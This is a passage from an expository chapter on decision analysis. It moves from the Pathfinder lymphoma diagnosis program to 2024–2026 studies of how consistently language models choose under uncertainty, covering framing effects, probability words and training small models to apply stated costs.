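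Lymphomas are difficult to diagnose. In one study of almost 9,000 lymphomas, experts changed general pathologists' diagnoses in up to 65% of the cases for certain diseases. A patient can die if a pathologist mistakes Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, for mononucleosis, a harmless infection that can look like it. The opposite mistake puts someone without cancer through painful cancer treatment.

Pathfinder covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features of the tissue and the patient. The pathologist entered a feature, and the program revised the probability of each disease by Bayes' theorem and suggested what to look at next. In one example, four observations of the tissue narrowed the list to a single disease, the early phase of AIDS.

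The project began in 1983. Its members expected that assuming features were independent would make the program too inaccurate, so they tried certainty factors and other substitutes for probability. They returned to probability after experiments and theoretical work. Their first probabilistic version still assumed independence, to save effort, but the later one included the links between features. Its more than 14,000 probabilities, some as small as one in a million, came mostly from one expert, Bharat Nathwani, because measuring them would have taken far too long. Heckerman and Nathwani evaluated both versions and found that including the links was worth the extra work and that the later version was at least as accurate as Nathwani.

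The values were harder to settle, because they should come from the patient. Suppose a patient has a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis and a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease. Treating for Hodgkin's disease at once is better only if missing it would be more than nine times as bad as treating it needlessly. Patients may disagree about this, and interviewing each one would cost too much. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (1978) describes earlier medical uses of decision theory as mainly about how an individual should choose. That leaves open whose values a program should use when a doctor is using it.

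When Heckerman and colleagues replaced one patient's values with another's, the diagnosis that Pathfinder recommended could change a great deal. In an informal study, the feature it suggested looking at next usually stayed the same, even when they used crude values that gave 1 for getting "benign" or "malignant" right and 0 for getting it wrong. They therefore had Pathfinder recommend observations and list probabilities, but not recommend a diagnosis. This division was sensible because the program did the part that depended mainly on medical knowledge and left the choice that depended on the patient's wishes to the patient and the doctors.

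The program still needed values to work out which observation was worth its cost, so its builders used Nathwani's. They had to put an unnecessary course of antibiotics and a missed cancer on the same scale. Ronald Howard had proposed a model in which the price of a risk is proportional to its size only when the risk is small. If the price were proportional for all risks, someone who would take a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for $1,000 would also agree to die for $10 million. Nathwani's answers put the price at about $20 per micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Paying $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics therefore counted as 5 micromorts, which gives that outcome a utility of 0.999995.

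For severe outcomes they asked about a magic pill. Nathwani imagined that he had Hodgkin's disease and that a pathologist had mistaken it for mononucleosis. A pill would cure him with probability 1 − p and otherwise kill him painlessly. As with the oil prospector's gambles, he found the p at which taking the pill was as good as living with the misdiagnosis, and the utility of the misdiagnosis was then 1 − p.

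There are more than 2ⁿ strategies for examining n remaining features, so Pathfinder evaluated one feature at a time. It calculated the value of information for each, subtracted the cost of examining it, and suggested the feature with the highest result. This shortcut can miss two observations that are worthwhile only together, as with the company that had to learn both its own cost and its rival's bid. Pathfinder's builders hadn't tested how often this happened, although Gorry had found earlier that the same shortcut did little harm in a program for congenital heart disease.

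### A language model fills in the tree

Pathfinder's knowledge took years to collect and covered one specialty. A language model already has something to say about almost any subject, so a program could ask it for the missing parts of a decision. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built a program that does this. The user gives a goal, a list of options and some background documents. For example, a farmer might want to know which fruit will bring in the most money next year and supply a government report on the fruit market. The program then takes four steps:

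1. It asks the language model which uncertain factors matter, such as the weather or export demand, and for a few possible values of each.
2. It asks how likely each value is, on a scale of phrases from "very likely" to "very unlikely", and turns the phrases into numbers.
3. It draws possible futures at random from these probabilities, pairs each with every option, and asks the language model to rank the pairs. It then fits a utility to each pair from the rankings.
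4. Ordinary code averages the utilities for each option and picks the highest.

The user can read every factor, probability and utility and see where a recommendation came from. The inputs now come from different places than in the medical programs:

| | Kidney program | Pathfinder | DeLLMa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Specialists | Specialists | User |
| Events | Specialists | Specialists | Language model |
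| Probabilities | Specialists | Mostly one specialist | Language model |
| Values | Specialists | One specialist, in place of the patient | Language model, from the user's stated goal |
| What the program recommends | A test or treatment | The next observation | One of the options |

Liu and colleagues tested the method on seven fruits grown in California, scoring each by its actual price times its yield the following year. Each set of two or more fruits was one problem, for 120 in all. They did the same with seven investments, where the best choice was the one that rose most in December 2023. DeLLMa, using OpenAI's GPT-4, found the best fruit in 73.3% of the problems and the best investment in 64.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, was right in 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly.

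Random guessing would find the best fruit in about 30% of the problems, so o1-preview was hardly better than chance. But the 120 problems all depend on one ranking of seven fruits in one year, so a method that knew only which fruit came first, and guessed whenever it was not on offer, would be right about 69% of the time. The better fruit score could come mostly from one correct judgment, and the investment problems have the same weakness. The test also scores choices by how they turned out, and a good decision can turn out badly.

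When the steps were checked separately, GPT-4's stated probabilities on the fruit problems were off by about 6 percentage points on average and those of Anthropic's Claude 3 by about 14, compared with about 3 for the weather forecasters of the 1960s. However, the models' forecasts hardly affected their choices. In a smaller run, GPT-4 found the best fruit in 60.0% of the problems with its own probabilities and in 58.3% when all the values of each factor were treated as equally likely.

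Most of the benefit must therefore have come from comparing specific futures and averaging. GPT-4's rankings were reasonable. They agreed with those of human judges on 70.4% of pairs, while the judges, who were the researchers themselves, agreed with one another on 77.5%. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one result is than another. The method infers the size of the gap from how consistently one result beats another, so a fruit that always earns $1 more could look far better than its rival. An analyst instead measures the gap by asking the decision maker about gambles.

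### Gambles with known odds

Language models have since become good at choosing when told the odds. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three tasks from experimental psychology. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on that box's colour. All five models picked the more common colour almost every time, even when the split was only 6 to 4, while people often didn't.

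Claude, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 finished with more points than the human players, GPT-4o with about as many, and Gemini with fewer. In a second task, players had to learn by experience which decks of cards paid best in the long run, and all five models beat the humans.

It is less clear that the models handled risk better. In the box task, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 staked around 90% of what they could at every split, while people staked about 25% at 6 to 4 and more when the odds improved. Betting the maximum is right for someone who wants the highest average score. If bets pay even money, a person whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would stake 20% at 6 to 4 and 80% at 9 to 1, which is closer to what people did. Whether either pattern is a mistake depends on what the points are worth to the player.

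### The same choice in other words

A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Describing the first programme as "400 people will die for certain" doesn't change the consequences, so any utility function ranks the two programmes the same way under both wordings. But people tend to choose the certain option under the first wording and gamble under the second.

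Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave choices like this to six models in November 2026. In some runs, a model could first read up to two, three or four cards with more detail about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the wording described gains:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
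|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, the wording changed every model's choices substantially. The cards seemed to help most of the models, but most of the added details counted against the gamble, so those details may have pushed the models towards the safe option without making them less sensitive to the wording. Of the 198 students who took a similar test, those who opened at most one card showed a gap of 19 points, though their gain and loss questions were about different topics.

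All six models were more than a year old, and the researchers had them answer without reasoning first. That matters because Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared 20 models in 2026 and found that conversational models were sensitive to the wording while reasoning models were not, as Chandramouli and Gernand report. A person who uses a model for advice can also ask the question both ways, as Raiffa did with his experts.

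Words for probabilities cause similar trouble. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had seven models choose between lotteries with exact probabilities. They then worked out which number each model treated as equal to a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely", much as an analyst does with a bag of red balls. When they replaced the exact probabilities with the matching phrases, the models' choices became less consistent and their apparent attitudes to risk and loss changed.

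In a 2026 study of high-stakes advice, also described by Chandramouli and Gernand, restating the probabilities in a standard form made seven models less sensitive to whether the question described a gain or a loss. The models included GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the researchers told these two not to calculate expected values, so the study shows what the models lean towards without doing the arithmetic, not what they can do. The result is still a good reason to convert words into numbers before choosing.

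### Measuring consistency without an answer key

For many decisions, nobody knows which choice was right. An insurer deciding which claims to investigate may never learn whether the others were honest. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measures instead how closely a chooser's decisions follow expected utility, whatever the chooser believes and wants. The formula is

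probability of choosing option a = exp(α × EU(a)) / (sum of exp(α × EU) over all the options),

where EU is expected utility. If α is 0, the chooser picks at random. The larger α is, the more reliably the best option wins.

Helzner tried this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tasks, choosing insurance claims to investigate and choosing among gambles on urns like Ellsberg's. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a model's output more random. For GPT-4o on the urns, the estimate of α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. If two options differ by 0.03 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, a model with these values would choose the better one about 96% of the time at temperature 0 and 83% at 1.5. GPT-4o's α also fell on the insurance claims, and the probability that α really declined as temperature rose was at least 0.98 in both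 tasks.

Claude's estimates moved up and down without a clear trend. On the claims, the study could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall was about 25. Temperature might therefore have affected Claude's estimates as much as GPT-4o's without the study detecting it.

The method infers beliefs and utilities from choices, and a few hundred choices provide little information about either. Someone who avoids urns with unknown odds can look like a perfect maximiser of expected utility who is pessimistic about those urns. A high α therefore can't show that the beliefs behind the choices are sensible. Helzner also warns against using α to rank models by how rational they are.

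### Training models to use the stated costs

The problem becomes easier if the researcher asks for the model's probability and states the costs. Suppose a college has to decide whether to offer extra support to a student who may drop out. Offering it needlessly has one cost, and failing to offer it to a student who then drops out has another. Offering support is better when the probability of dropping out is at least

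p* = cost of needless support / (cost of needless support + cost of a missed dropout).

If these costs are 100 and 1,000, p* is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares three other forms of the instruction that should all lead to the same choices: telling a model to act when the probability is above 33%, telling it that a missed case costs twice as much as a false alarm, and offering it a bet at 2 to 1.

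*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on small models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Horvitz, who had worked on Pathfinder, was one of the researchers. They took 200 cases from 20 public datasets, in fields such as medicine, finance and education, and asked each model for the probability of an event from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, varying only the costs, in five combinations, and the description, in eight versions such as an insurance policy, a bet or a choice about intervening. Each way of prompting a model produced 16,000 decisions.

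The design separates two mistakes. A model may change its probability when only the stakes have changed, or it may choose an action that contradicts the probability it just gave. Both were common. When the six models, versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, answered without showing their working, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own probabilities. Their probabilities also shifted once the costs appeared, by roughly 0.16 to 0.24 more than they varied between repeated answers.

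The researchers then trained the models on examples that kept the original probability and applied the formula to it. They tested them on fields and descriptions that the training had left out:

- **Applying the costs.** After training with worked calculations, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen3.5 models chose wrongly on fewer than 2% of the decisions with familiar descriptions. Simply asking them to calculate step by step had already brought their errors down to 5–8%.
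- **Unfamiliar descriptions.** Training on short answers without working still left errors on 16–43% of decisions when the description was of a completely new kind. The worked calculations also transferred poorly, and three models did worse on new kinds of description than with step-by-step prompting alone.
- **Keeping the probability steady.** Training on short answers cut the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. New descriptions hardly affected this, but new subjects doubled or tripled it.

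Small models can therefore learn the arithmetic well, but they still have trouble recognising the same decision when it is presented differently. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier tests found the leading models fairly but not perfectly coherent. They trained their models for coherence, on examples that never used the student's actual outcome. A trained model that badly misjudges the risk of dropping out will still act consistently with its wrong estimate.

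In the last part of the study, the researchers took half the cases and replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one saying that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. Without the cost of needless support, p* could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a model has no basis for a choice. When a cost was missing, the model was supposed to give its probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide. Untrained models answering directly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11–43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%, with Gemma 4 12B reaching 99.7%.

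Training one model both to check for missing costs and to do the calculation made it worse at deciding. The researchers therefore trained a separate model for each job, and passed only the complete problems to the one that did the calculation. For five of the six models, this combination was the most accurate system and got 88–99% of the cases right from start to finish. MYCIN's tetracycline rule had no such check, because it did not take the value of avoiding stained teeth as an input.

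Declining to decide is safer than inventing a cost, but an analyst can often work out how high the unknown cost would have to be to change the choice. Suppose the model puts the student's chance of dropping out at 0.8 and a missed dropout costs 1,000. Offering support is then the better choice if supporting a student who would have stayed costs less than 4,000. The college may not know the exact cost, but it can probably say whether it is below 4,000.
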